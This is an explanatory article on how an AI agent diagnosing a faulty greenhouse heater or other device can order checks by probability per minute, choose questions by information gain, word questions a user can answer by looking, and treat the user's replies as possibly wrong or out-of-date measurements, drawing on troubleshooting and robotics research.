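An agent can look for gaps in its knowledge without estimating any probability. *RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) describes a robot agent that writes questions about an action's preconditions, the conditions that must hold for it to work. Before putting a mug in a coffee machine, the agent asked whether the robot was holding the mug, whether the machine was within reach and whether anything was already inside. Its tools found a cup in the way, which a fixed list of checks for "place" actions missed because it didn't include that condition.

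On 260 simulated household test cases, RAIDER, running on GPT-4o, correctly explained the problem, or recognised that there wasn't one, 88.8% of the time. Fixed checks scored 22.8%, partly because they couldn't handle requests in ordinary language. A model given a full description of the scene scored 58.7%, so having the information wasn't enough. When Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues removed the step in which RAIDER writes its questions, its score fell to 71.4%.

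This suits hidden facts better than a confidence score does, because the agent looks for evidence and can't pass a check just by feeling sure. For the heater, it might list these conditions:

| Condition | Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The firmware controls the right pin | wiring notes | read the notes |
| The temperature sensor responds | live readings | run a test |
| The low voltage switches the relay on | none | ask the user |
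| The heater has power | none | ask the user |

RAIDER would probably leave out the last two conditions. It prompts its model to write only questions that its tools can answer, and it involves a person only later, when another model plans how to recover from the problem and might ask, for example, where to find a clean mug. A device agent would need to keep the questions that its tools can't answer and pass them to the user, which Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues did not test.

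To write the questions, the model must also identify the right conditions to ask about. In 47.4% of RAIDER's failures, it had skipped a necessary check. It did worst on problems with an object's properties, such as whether something can be opened. It explained only 68.4% of these cases correctly and sometimes assumed the answer. An agent that has never encountered a latching relay may likewise fail to ask whether the user has one. Listing a device type's known failure points in the prompt could help, although Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues warn that task-specific knowledge may make the system less adaptable.

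## Choosing which observation to request first

An agent that lists what must be true for a device to work may find several things that only the user can check. The order matters because each check takes the user's time, and the user can stop once they find the fault.

Suppose the greenhouse heater has stopped coming on. The agent has confirmed that the firmware drives the right pin, so it suspects the fuse, the relay or the heater's supply wire. The user will unplug the heater before each check. The agent's estimates are:

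| Part | Probability that it is the fault | Minutes to check | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Relay | 0.3 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Wire | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

Checking the faults from most to least likely takes the user 12.9 minutes on average, while following the order in the last column (fuse, relay, wire) takes 11 minutes.

### Probability divided by time

The last column comes from decision-theoretic troubleshooting, a method that Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse developed at Microsoft in the 1990s for devices such as printers and cars. Earlier diagnostic programs tried to identify the fault. The 1995 article *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* argues that people mainly want the device repaired, so a program should look for the plan with the lowest *expected cost of repair*. If the user checks parts 1, 2, 3 and so on, repairing the faulty one when they find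 it, this is

ECR = Σ [(1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ₋₁) · Cᵢ + pᵢ · Rᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability that part i is the fault, Cᵢ is the cost of checking it and Rᵢ is the cost of repairing it. The expression in round brackets is the probability that the user gets as far as part i. For the heater, the checks take 1 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 minutes. This includes checking the wire when it is the only suspect left, because the user still has to find the break. The repair times don't affect the order, since the user ends up repairing the same part either way.

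Comparing two neighbouring checks shows why dividing by time gives the best order. Checking the fuse just before the relay saves 1 minute on average, because there is a 0.2 probability that the fuse is at fault and the user can skip the 5-minute relay check. Checking the relay first saves only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes. In general, part i should come before part j when pᵢCⱼ > pⱼCᵢ, or equivalently when pᵢ/Cᵢ > pⱼ/Cⱼ. Swapping two neighbours doesn't affect the rest of the plan, so if an order breaks this rule, the user can save time by swapping a neighbouring pair.

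The proof assumes that exactly one part is faulty, that a check always gives the right answer, and that the effort a check takes doesn't depend on what the user has already done. It also assumes that the user observes nothing else along the way except whether the device works. The assumption about effort often fails in real repairs. If the relay and the wire are under the same cover, for example, the user only has to open it once, and the agent could treat the two checks as a single request.

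Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, add the option of calling service, which is expensive but certain to work. They treat it as a repair with a probability of 1, so it becomes the next step when 1 divided by its cost is greater than every remaining probability-to-cost ratio. An agent could use the same comparison to decide when to stop asking the user to check parts and suggest an electrician.

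### Observations that bear on several faults

Some observations give information about a part without examining it. When a car won't start, looking at the headlights gives some information about the battery and takes much less time than testing it. Suppose the greenhouse has a fan that shares the heater's fuse and supply wire but not its relay. If the fan is running, the relay must be at fault, and checking it takes 5 minutes. If the fan has stopped, which has a probability of 0.7, the fault is in the fuse or the wire, and checking the fuse and then the wire takes 9.1 minutes on average. The expected time falls from 11 minutes to 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 9.1 = 7.9 minutes, so the agent should ask about the fan first if the question takes less than 3.1 minutes.

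Comparing whole plans soon becomes impractical. Heckerman and colleagues calculated that a decision tree for 5 components and 3 observations would have nearly 340,000 endpoints. Their program therefore assumes that it can make only one more such observation before relying on checks and repairs. It calculates each option's expected cost over the possible replies, chooses the option with the lowest, and recalculates once it has the result. This method is fast, but it can miss observations that are useful only together, such as the relay's polarity and which contact the user wired.

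The agent can also ask too early. If restarting the controller takes a minute and clears 60% of faults, a question asked before the restart is unnecessary 60% of the time. The agent should compare asking now with never asking and with asking after the most promising repair has failed.

This comparison made a large difference in printer troubleshooting. Langseth and Jensen (2003), in *Decision theoretic troubleshooting of coherent systems*, describe BATS, a web tool that guides inexperienced users through printer repairs. The table gives results for nine of its troubleshooting models, each covering one kind of printing problem:

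| How the program planned | Average excess over the cheapest plan |
|---|---|
| Repairs only | 59.2% |
| Repairs and questions, comparing "ask now" with "never ask" | 21.5% |
| The same, but also considering a question after the best repair | 2.5% |

In two of the nine models, considering only whether to ask a question now or never led to worse results than asking no questions. In one of them, the expected cost was 205.5 with questions, 155.1 without, and 129.2 under the lowest-cost plan. These figures are calculated from the models and don't measure how much time real printer users saved, but they suggest that an agent can lose most of the benefit of a good question by asking it before an easy repair.

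### Repairs and settings as tests

Some parts are easier to replace than to inspect. In Breese and Heckerman's 1996 printing example, it is very hard to tell whether a driver file is corrupt, but the user can reinstall it and see whether the printer works. The ratio rule treats the repair as a check that takes as much effort as the repair itself. If the printer still doesn't work, the program lowers the probability of that fault and raises the probabilities of the others.

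A failed repair doesn't always rule out a part, because the user may have done the repair incorrectly. BATS allows for this, for example when a user seats a new network card badly and doesn't notice. Langseth and Jensen therefore multiply the probability that a part is the fault by the probability that the user repairs it properly, then divide by the cost. If the heater's relay is the fault with probability 0.3 and users fit a new one correctly 90% of the time, a swap works with probability 0.27. When a swap doesn't work, the relay circuit is still the fault with probability 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. An agent that ruled out the relay at this point could keep asking the user to check parts that work.

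The user can also change a setting to see which half of a system is at fault. When a computer can't print to a network printer, printing to a local printer instead helps to separate problems on the computer from problems on the network. Breese and Heckerman compared three ways to begin:

| First step | Expected minutes in total |
|---|---|
| Check that the network printer is on and online | 13.62 |
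| Ask where the printer is | 13.71 |
| Print locally | 12.98 |

The location question was the best of the purely passive observations, but it took more time than it saved. Printing locally took 2 minutes, including restoring the setting. The repair then took an average of 7.07 more minutes if the local print worked and 13.83 if it failed.

Changing a setting or replacing a part can also make earlier observations out of date. In another of Breese and Heckerman's examples, the printer icon on the screen is grey and the user then restores the network connection. The old observation may no longer describe the icon, but it is still evidence that the icon might be stuck on grey. Breese and Heckerman represent the icon before and after the repair separately, and link both to a single unknown describing how the icon responds to the connection. This lets the program use the old observation without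 treating it as the current state.

The ratio rule can fail when one repair fixes several faults or when a failure involves more than one part. In an example from Langseth and Jensen, every repair costs 1, and the one most likely to work has a 0.62 probability of success. Starting with that repair gives an expected cost of 1.53, even when the program recalculates the ratios after each failure. Two other repairs, with probabilities of 0.53 and 0.49, together cover every fault, and using those gives an expected cost of 1.47. Finding the best order is computationally hard in such cases, but the loss from using the rule was usually small. In tests on three systems with random costs and probabilities, a more thorough search found a better order in 4–9% of runs, with an average difference of 4–5% in those runs.

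Heckerman and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated cases of a car that wouldn't start. The average cost was $154, compared with $298 for a fixed order that began with the cheapest inspections and $457 for a random order. Knowing the cause from the start would have reduced the average to $127. In a simulation of printing problems, adding configuration changes reduced the average repair time from 14.4 minutes to 13.4.

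The car results are probably optimistic, because the simulated faults came from the same probabilities that the program used to plan. A real agent's probabilities will be less accurate. For BATS, a team of six or seven experts supplied the probabilities, and the largest model had about 80 repairs and 40 questions. A language model can list repairs, questions and probabilities for almost any device in seconds, but nobody has checked those probabilities.

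### What active learning adds

*Active learning* is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples people should label for it. For instance, a program that learns to spot bad solder joints in photographs could ask an engineer to label the photographs it would learn the most from. Researchers have developed several ways to choose these examples, and an agent can apply the same ideas when choosing its questions.

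The simplest method is *uncertainty sampling*, in which the agent asks about whatever it is least sure of. For the heater, that is the wire, because its probability of being the fault is 0.5. Starting with the wire takes 12.5 or 12.9 minutes on average, depending on which part is checked next. The method does not account for the time each check takes or for replies that would be uncertain whatever the state of the device. For example, the agent may be unable to predict whether the user will say the heater "sounds different lately", yet learn nothing about the fault from the answer.

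*Query by committee* trains several models and asks the question on which their predictions differ most. An agent could do something similar by assuming each possible fault in turn and predicting the user's reply. Asking whether the fan is running would be useful, because it would have stopped if the fuse or the wire were the fault but would still be running if the relay were. The heater would be cold with any of the three faults, so asking whether it is cold would be pointless.

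*Expected information gain* puts a number on this disagreement:

EIG(question) = H(reply) − average of H(reply | state)

H is entropy, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the reply. The average is the uncertainty about the reply that would remain if the agent already knew the device's state. PROUR uses the same subtraction to measure uncertainty about the goal. The fan question has a gain of 0.88 bits if the reply is always right. The vague question about the heater's sound may have one bit of uncertainty in both terms, which would make its gain zero. Choosing questions this way is called *Bayesian experimental design*.

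The formula also accounts for mistaken reports. If the user reports the fan correctly 95% of the time, the gain falls from 0.88 bits to 0.62. Dividing the gain by time lets the agent compare people as well as questions. A one-minute glance by this user gives 0.62 bits per minute, while a technician who needed 10 minutes to give an error-free answer would give 0.09, so the agent should ask the user first. The same calculation puts the heater checks in the right order, with the fuse first at 0.36 bits per minute, then the relay at 0.18 and the wire at 0.10.

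### Information that doesn't help the repair

A question can provide a lot of information and still be useless. Suppose the user has found that the fuse and the wire are fine, so the fault is on the relay board. The fault is equally likely to be in any of four components, and the user has a spare board. Asking which component failed would give 2 bits, more than twice as much as the fan question. But the user would swap the board whatever the answer was, so testing the components would waste time.

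An agent can avoid this mistake by measuring information about the repair instead of the fault. The four failures lead to one repair, so the gain becomes zero. Information gain is still not a reliable guide, because it doesn't account for whether a test also fixes the fault. Suppose the fault is in one of two sealed modules, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the user can test each only by replacing it, which takes 10 minutes. Replacing either module gives 0.47 bits, because the result would show which one was faulty. But starting with the likelier module takes 11 minutes on average, while starting with the other takes 19.

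The difference arises because active learning usually trains a program for use on many cases. A label for one photograph helps the program recognise bad joints on thousands of other boards, and the label stays true while the program learns. An agent repairing a heater has only one device, and each repair may change its state. The agent can also stop once the heater works, even if it never learns exactly what was wrong.

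Stopping once the device works isn't always wise. A new fuse may get a mains heater working for a while without removing the short circuit that blew the old one. BATS stops as soon as the printer works, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is another failed print job. With the heater, the agent should count the repair as complete only when it has a good explanation for the blown fuse. A question about the cause may then be well worth asking, because the answer can change the repair.

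### Language models that choose by information gain

Language models make these methods practical for open-ended problems because they can suggest the possible states, the questions and the likely replies. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on Twenty Questions. Like Dong and colleagues' system, its system predicts the reply to each proposed question for every possible target, but it asks the question with the highest expected information gain, without weighing what a correct answer is worth. The model suggests the possible targets itself, and at each turn the system discards any that contradict earlier answers.

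Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century:

| Question | Uncertainty about the reply | Average uncertainty if the target were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

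Uncertainty sampling would rate the last two questions about equally. The reply about metal is hard to predict, but knowing who the man was would make it only slightly easier.

Choudhury and colleagues report that the system improved success by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions. They also changed parts of the system to see which mattered. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the success rates were:

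| How the model chose | Animals | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt for an informative question | 45% | 45% |
| Its own pick from the list of proposed questions | 70% | 50% |
| Most uncertain reply | 88% | 64% |
| Information gain, without discarding contradicted targets | 25% | 52% |
| Information gain, full system | 93% | 86% |

Removing the check against earlier answers reduced performance on animals far more than using a cruder way to choose questions did. The same mistake with a device would be to keep asking questions that test the fuse after the user has reported that the fan is running. An agent can avoid this by checking every suspected fault against every reply before choosing the next question.

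This calculation makes BED-LLM slow. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, measured an average of 2,376 seconds per game, or almost 40 minutes, which is probably longer than a person standing at a device would wait. They instead trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, by rewarding questions with high information gain, so it didn't need to do the calculation during the game. Its games took 39 seconds, and it solved more of them than BED-LLM in most categories. Letting the same model reason before each question without this training lowered its success in every category.

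*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) combined a similar reward with one for guessing the target. This more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate, at less than a twenty-fifth of BED-LLM's running cost. A 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants, so the benefit may shrink as models get better at the game without help.

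Diagnosing a hidden circuit is closer to repairing a device. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, gave a model three hidden logic circuits, each with three inputs. The model could choose a circuit, set its input values and see the output, which was always correct. It had 18 queries to work out all 24 possible outputs. Without further training, Llama-3.1-8B never managed this. After training on examples from a program that chose queries by information gain and wrote down its beliefs as it went, the model got all 24 right in 93% of cases. It did so in 59% of cases when the example program chose queries at random. Better queries therefore accounted for much of the improvement, though the model also had to learn to combine the answers.

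It is less clear whether such skill carries over to new problems. When Li, Chang and Garcia trained a model on two of their three puzzles, it did no better than an untrained model on the third. Kriz and colleagues had more success when they trained a model on guessing games about diseases in three specialties, then had it question a simulated patient. The rate of correct diagnoses in other specialties rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. The test had only 92 cases, so some of the gain could be chance. Moving from one set of diseases to another is also a smaller step than moving from films to circuits. A model trained on printer problems might therefore do well with scanners but not with a greenhouse.

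The list of possible states also affects which questions seem useful. Kriz and colleagues trained one model using a list that contained only mammals, then asked it to identify animals of any kind. During training, "Is it a mammal?" had provided no information, because the answer was always yes. The model did worse than an untrained one on other animals, and it did worse on mammals than a model trained on a mixed list. Similarly, an agent that considers only firmware bugs will see no value in asking about a wire.

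Most of these systems consider only the next question. Kriz and colleagues also rewarded a model for information gained over two questions, and it learned to ask first for context that was uninformative on its own but made the next question much more useful. The improvement was large in a task designed to require planning two questions ahead and smaller in ordinary Twenty Questions. Such planning may be necessary more often for devices than for guessing games, because the meaning of one observation often depends on how the user has wired something else.

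None of these experiments involved a state that changed during questioning or questions that took different amounts of time, and the results don't show how well a model would choose checks for a real repair. For a heater with three suspected causes, an agent can choose without special training or 40 minutes of calculation by having the language model estimate the probabilities and times, then using a few lines of code to compare the expected minutes left after each possible request.

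## Wording a question the user can answer by looking

The agent could ask "Is the fan circuit live?" or "Is the fan turning?" to learn the same fact about the greenhouse fan, but the user can answer only the second question by looking.

"Is the relay working?" asks the user for a diagnosis. "Working" could mean that the relay's light is on, that it clicks, or that the heater gets warm. A user who says yes may have checked only one of these, and the agent won't know which. The agent usually knows more than the user about what an observation implies, so it should ask for the observation and draw the conclusion itself.

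*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a robot that escorts visitors to meetings. CoBot can plan a route through a building the visitor doesn't know, but it sometimes loses track of where it is. The visitor, who can easily read a door label, then clicks on the robot's position on a map. An answer of "near the stairs" would leave the robot with more to work out.

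### The part, the place and the moment

Users often don't know what a part is called. *Incremental Knowledge*, a paper on robots that learn by asking questions, points out that in a busy street "the red car behind the bus" may work better than "1965 Ford Mustang". Similarly, "the blue block next to the screw terminals" can help someone who has never seen a relay, and shows which relay the agent means if there are two.

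Some descriptions depend on where the user stands. A motor that turns clockwise when seen from one end turns anticlockwise when seen from the other, so it is safer to ask whether the vent moved up or down.

The agent should also say when to look. An LED may flash for half a second at start-up, and a user who reads the question afterwards has to rely on memory. The agent should instead describe what to watch, wait for the user to type "ready", and then restart the board.

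People notice some features more readily than others. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a system that asks which of several similar objects a person wants. It asks about the attribute with the highest information gain and, when attributes tie, chooses the one people find easiest. The ranking came from 1,200 people who looked at a picture of an object, closed it, and ordered features such as colour, size and printed text by how memorable and useful they were. The system identified the right object 88.5% of the time on a set of 120 scenes, and people rated its questions as easy to answer.

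When the question is about a device, ease of answering should probably do more than break ties between questions. A question that splits the possible faults evenly gives 1 bit of information if the reply is always right, but only 0.19 bits if users get it right 75% of the time. The question about the fan, which users could answer correctly 95% of the time, gave 0.62 bits.

### Listed answers, yes-or-no questions and open ones

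People like listed options when there are very few of them. In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz had 30 people imagine telling a robot to pick up a mug from a table with several on it. With two mugs, 70% wanted the robot to name both instead of asking "Which mug would you like?" Only 20% wanted a list with three mugs, and 13% or fewer did with four to six. An earlier study by Marge and Rudnicky found that people preferred listed options to yes-or-no and open questions. Williams and Scheutz's results suggest that this preference holds only for short lists.

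Questions with two possible answers are also quick to answer. *ProCompNav* (2026) tested questions from a robot searching for a particular object. All 20 participants preferred two-answer questions to open ones, and answered them in a median of 2.69 seconds, compared with 9.25 seconds for open questions.

Neither result shows that the answers are more accurate. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) measured accuracy in a system that works out which program a user wants. People answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately than questions about what the program should output for a given input, and took about as long. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), a study of gathering information from clients, found that when an AI asked the questions, answers were clearer if people could choose from options than if they wrote free text.

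All four studies concern what people want or mean, and nobody had to inspect hardware. Someone who wants the red mug already knows it, so a long list of options only gives them more to read. Three or four short descriptions could help a person looking at an unfamiliar circuit board, who may not know what the possible states look like, even if that many would be tedious in the mug task.

Each option should describe what the user can see. For a light, "on steadily", "blinking" and "off" do this, but "normal" requires the user to know what normal looks like. The list should also include "something else", because the light might be flickering or the wrong colour.

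The answer choices should also include "can't tell". If sunlight is falling on the LED and the only choices are on and off, the user has to guess, and the agent will treat the guess as an observation. It helps to separate "I can't find the light" from "I can see it but I'm not sure", because the user needs a better description in the first case and may need to shade the light in the second.

The options in a question about physical state should be worded differently from those in a preference question. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), which studies clarifying questions on subjects such as choosing a smart lock, each option came with a benefit and a downside so that people could see the trade-off. That is sensible when the user is making a choice, but when they are reporting what they see, telling them that one answer means the job is finished and the other means rewiring the heater gives them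 a reason to prefer the first.

The agent can still say what the answer will decide, as long as the wording is neutral, as in "This tells me whether my signal reaches the relay board." Kruijff and Brenner (2009), in *Phrasing Questions*, argue that a robot's question should make clear what it is about and what kind of answer the robot is looking for. They support this with argument rather than an experiment, but 80% of Williams and Scheutz's participants preferred a question that showed that the robot had understood their goal. A user who knows the question's purpose can also mention something the agent didn't think to ask about, such as a loose cable between the two boards.

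### Photographs and exact readings

A description in the user's own words loses detail when the agent needs a part number, a wiring layout or a measurement. "It says 5 volts" could refer to the label on a relay or the reading on a meter, and a user might say "about 5" when the supply has dropped to 4.6 volts. The agent should ask the user to copy printed characters exactly, or to give every digit of a reading and its unit.

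For wiring, a photograph is usually better than a description, and it can reveal a fault nobody suspected. The agent should say what the photograph needs to show, such as the whole relay board with the terminal labels readable. Asking for both a wide shot and a close-up may avoid a second request, because a close-up of a terminal doesn't show which board it is on. To find out whether an LED is blinking, a short video or a count of flashes in ten seconds is better than a photograph, which may catch the LED between flashes.

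### What a robot should tell the person it asks

Experiments on the content of robots' questions go back at least to *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009). The CoBot paper cites this work in explaining why the robot has visitors click on a map, which the paper calls the most specific question the robot could ask.

In 2012 the same three researchers published two further experiments involving 48 Pittsburgh residents, summarised in the blog post *Ask The Right Question* (2012). In one, a toy robot watched people build with children's blocks and asked for help identifying the blocks' shapes and colours. In the other, a mobile robot led people through a building and asked for help finding a room. The participants had limited time and were free to ignore the robot.

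The researchers varied four things the robot could include with its question: the context, its own prediction of the answer, how uncertain it was, and feedback about its sensors. One combination produced the most accurate replies in both experiments, and it did better than the one specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best. This is a reason to test question wording on users instead of trusting a designer's judgement.

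According to the blog post, the robots had to put their questions in context to get correct answers. People also took more care when a robot expressed uncertainty, even though they didn't seem to notice its uncertainty. An agent can give context and express uncertainty in one sentence: "The log shows the relay switching, but I can't see whether it does."

Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, compared these kinds of information in two labelling tasks, one where people labelled their own activities and one where they sorted a stranger's emails into folders. People asked about a device can also differ in how familiar they are with it. The person who wired the greenhouse may need less context than a neighbour who is watering the plants.

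### Leading questions

Telling the user what the agent expects may help them understand the question, but it may also lead them to agree. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which 100 people watched a slide show of a theft and then answered questions from either a person or a small robot. Some questions mentioned objects that had not been in the scene. When a person asked these questions, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of witnesses who had not been misled. The article presents a robot interviewer as a way to avoid the problem.

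An agent makes a similar mistake if it asks what colour the light next to the fuse is when there is no light there. The risk is probably smaller for a device because the user can look again, while the witnesses had only their memory. The risk is greater for something brief, such as a flash at start-up.

A machine's suggestions can influence people's answers. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers had an assistant try to sway people's answers in a general knowledge quiz, and people went along with it significantly more often when it had a human voice than when it used text. This matters for repairs because a technician with both hands full may well be using a voice assistant.

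A leading question can make a yes weaker evidence. In the LED example, a neutral question to a user who is 95% accurate could raise the agent's belief in "blinking" from 0.7 to 0.98. Suppose the agent instead asks "It's blinking now, isn't it?", and 30% of users say yes without really looking. The chance of a yes is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965 if the LED is blinking and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 if it is dark, so a yes raises the agent's belief only to 0.87. A no is as informative as before, because everyone who says no has looked. The harm is greatest when the agent is wrong and the user agrees, since a failed repair can then be reported as a success.

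The evidence is stronger for telling people where to look and what kinds of answer are possible than for telling them which answer to expect, but it doesn't show that an agent should always hide its guess. A list of options gives the user most of the help that a guess would, without favouring one of them. The agent can also ask for the user's opinion of its guess after getting the observation. Espressif's model prompt for debugging similarly has the user write the expected and observed behaviour on separate lines.

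### One message or several

Four of the five visitors who tried CoBot felt it asked for help too often. Grouping questions can reduce interruptions, and 14 of 20 people in a second *ProCompNav* experiment preferred to get their questions in a batch. They also answered batched questions slightly faster, with a median of 5.28 seconds per question instead of 6.27.

The agent can ask for three checks in one message if each is worth making whatever the others show, and none changes what the others would show. For example, it could ask what number is printed on the relay, whether the display is lit, and which terminal the vent motor's red wire goes to, so that the user can check all three in one trip to the greenhouse. Numbering the questions makes it easier to see if the user has skipped one.

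The three checks on the broken heater are different because the user can stop after finding the fault. Stopping there takes 11 minutes on average if the checks are made in the best order, while making all three takes 17. But asking for one check at a time takes 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 messages on average. If each message adds w minutes of waiting and walking, asking for one check at a time takes 11 + 2.3w minutes and asking for all three at once takes 17 + w. The single message is faster when w is more than about 4.6 minutes.

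A single message with a stopping rule does better than either: "Check the fuse first. If it has blown, stop there and tell me. If not, check the relay." This takes 11 + w minutes. It works only if the user can tell what the result means and the agent has nothing to do between the two checks. If the agent has to change the firmware between them, or needs the first reply to know whether the next step is safe, it has to ask one question at a time.

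### Checks near mains power, heat or moving parts

The safety instruction should come first in the message, because people may start acting before they have read to the end. It should also ask for something the user can confirm, such as pulling a plug out of the wall. Telling the user "I've switched the heater off" is not enough, because if the agent has the relay's polarity wrong, its off command will turn the heater on.

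After asking the user to disconnect the power, the agent should wait for confirmation before describing the next step. It should prefer checks that leave the cover closed. If the answer requires measuring inside a live mains enclosure, the agent should suggest an electrician.

The agent should never ask the user to touch a part to check whether it is hot. The greenhouse controller has a temperature sensor, so it can detect a rise over ten minutes without involving anyone. If a part will move, the agent needs to tell the user when the movement will start, how long it will last and how to stop it. Every such request should also allow the user to decline: "If you can't reach the plug safely, leave it and tell me."

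### Two questions rewritten

Suppose the controller has a clear cover and its own low-voltage supply, and the agent wants to know why the heater isn't coming on. A poor question would be "Is the relay working?" A better version is:

> Please unplug the power lead for the heater and fan from the wall socket, and leave the controller's cover closed. Let me know when you've done that. I'll then switch the relay's signal back and forth every five seconds for half a minute. Please watch the small light beside the blue block on the right-hand board. Does it go on and off, stay on, stay off, or do something else? If you can't find it or can't tell, please say so. Your answer will help me work out whether my signal reaches the relay board.

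This version asks about a light and says where it is and when to watch it, whereas the original asked for a diagnosis. Because the signal alternates, the question works for both active-low and active-high relays. The last sentence avoids overstating what the answer can show, since the light may work even if the relay's contacts are stuck. The agent would need another check before ruling out the relay.

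The second poor question is "The vent motor's turning the right way now, isn't it?" It suggests the answer and doesn't explain which way is right. The vent could also be at one end of its travel, where running the motor the wrong way might strain it, so the agent should begin with a separate question:

> Without touching the roof vent, please tell me whether it is fully closed, partly open or fully open, or whether you can't tell.

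If the vent is partly open, the agent can continue:

> Keep your hands, hair and clothing away from the vent and the motor, and stand where you can reach the motor's power switch. When you type "ready", I'll run the motor for one second. Watch the loose edge of the vent. Does it move up, move down or stay still, or can't you tell? If it jams or sounds strained, switch the motor off before you reply. I'll use your answer to set the direction for opening.

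The user no longer has to judge whether the direction is right or work out which end of the motor to look at. The agent sends two messages because it needs the first reply to know whether running the motor is safe. If the vent is fully open or fully closed, or the user can't tell, the agent should leave the motor off and find another way to check.

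## Using the reply as a measurement that may be wrong or out of date

Suppose the user watches the one-second motor test and types "it moved up". It's safer for the agent to treat this reply like a sensor reading, which is sometimes wrong and describes the device at one moment, than to store it as a fact and never question it. Robotics researchers have modeled human helpers as sensors since at least 2007, beginning with a helper who makes no mistakes.

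### A helper who is always there and always right

*Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) describes an agent that gets no observations from the world. At each step it either acts or consults an oracle, which reveals the exact state for a fixed penalty. The oracle is available in every state and may be a person or a very accurate sensor. Separating acting from asking makes planning much easier, and the paper's algorithm could handle a problem with hundreds of thousands of action-states.

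*Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the exact answer and the fixed cost, but its agent also receives ordinary noisy observations. The paper points out that being able to ask later can change what the agent should do now. For example, trying a quick firmware change that might not work may be sensible if the user can report the result afterwards. If nobody will be there to look, a slower change that works either way may be better.

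The oracle is a fair model of a user who is copying a part number from a label, but a poor model of one who is watching for a half-second flash or is away.

### Availability, accuracy and cost

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, replace the oracle with ordinary office workers. Like CoBot, their robot can lose track of where it is, but it asks the person in the office beside it instead of a visitor. The person tells the robot where it is but not where to go. The model is called a HOP-POMDP, short for "human observation provider", and gives the person at each location s three numbers:

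availability αₛ = P(any reply | s, robot asks)

accuracy ηₛ = P(correct reply | s, robot asks) / αₛ

cost λₛ = what the robot pays if the person replies

If someone replies to 80% of questions (their availability) and 95% of their replies are correct (their accuracy), a question gets a correct reply with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, a wrong one with probability 0.04, and no reply with probability 0.2.

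Silence can be informative in this model. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be outside office A, whose occupant replies 90% of the time, or office B, whose occupant replies 20% of the time. If nobody replies, the probability that the robot is outside B rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. But an agent usually can't learn anything about a greenhouse relay from the user's silence, because the user is just as likely to be away whichever kind of relay it is.

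The robot can try people who are often out because it loses nothing when a question goes unanswered. An agent that has to wait for the reply gains less from asking such people, since each unanswered question delays its work. Asking about the relay saved 9 minutes on average, after a deduction for the question itself, when the user always replied and was right 95% of the time. If the user replies only 70% of the time, the saving falls to 6.3 minutes, and if each unanswered question also delays the job by 20 minutes, it falls to 0.3 minutes.

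### Learning how reliable someone is

A robot new to a building doesn't know anyone's availability or accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues' learning algorithm, LM-HOP, estimates both while the robot works. It sometimes takes a random action, so that it also tries people its current plan would ignore. After each question it updates its estimates, but it can't be sure whom it asked, because it isn't sure where it is. It therefore spreads the result over every place it might be:

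no reply: αₛ ← (1 − b(s)/t) · αₛ

reply: αₛ ← (1 − b(s)/t) · αₛ + b(s)/t

where b(s) is the robot's belief that it is at s and t is the number of runs so far. Suppose that on run 10 the robot gives office A a probability of 0.8 and office B a probability of 0.2, and estimates both availabilities at 0.5. If nobody replies, the estimate for A falls to 0.46 and the estimate for B to 0.49. Some of the blame goes to the wrong person, so the estimates may never settle on exactly the true values.

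The robot updates its estimates of people's accuracy in a similar way. A reply of "you're at A" raises the estimate for the person at A and lowers everyone else's, in proportion to the robot's belief about where it is. The robot makes a new plan only when a statistical test shows that the estimates differ significantly from those used for the current plan.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested LM-HOP on a simulated problem with five states. From state 1, the robot moves to state 2 or 3 without knowing which it has reached. Its next move earns or loses 10 points, and the move that wins from state 2 loses from state 3. There is a person in each of these two states who can tell the robot where it is, but the robot gives up 1 point to ask. Their answers were always right, and their true availabilities were 0.7 and 0.4. LM-HOP's estimates of these availabilities started at 0 and reached 0.67 and 0.41.

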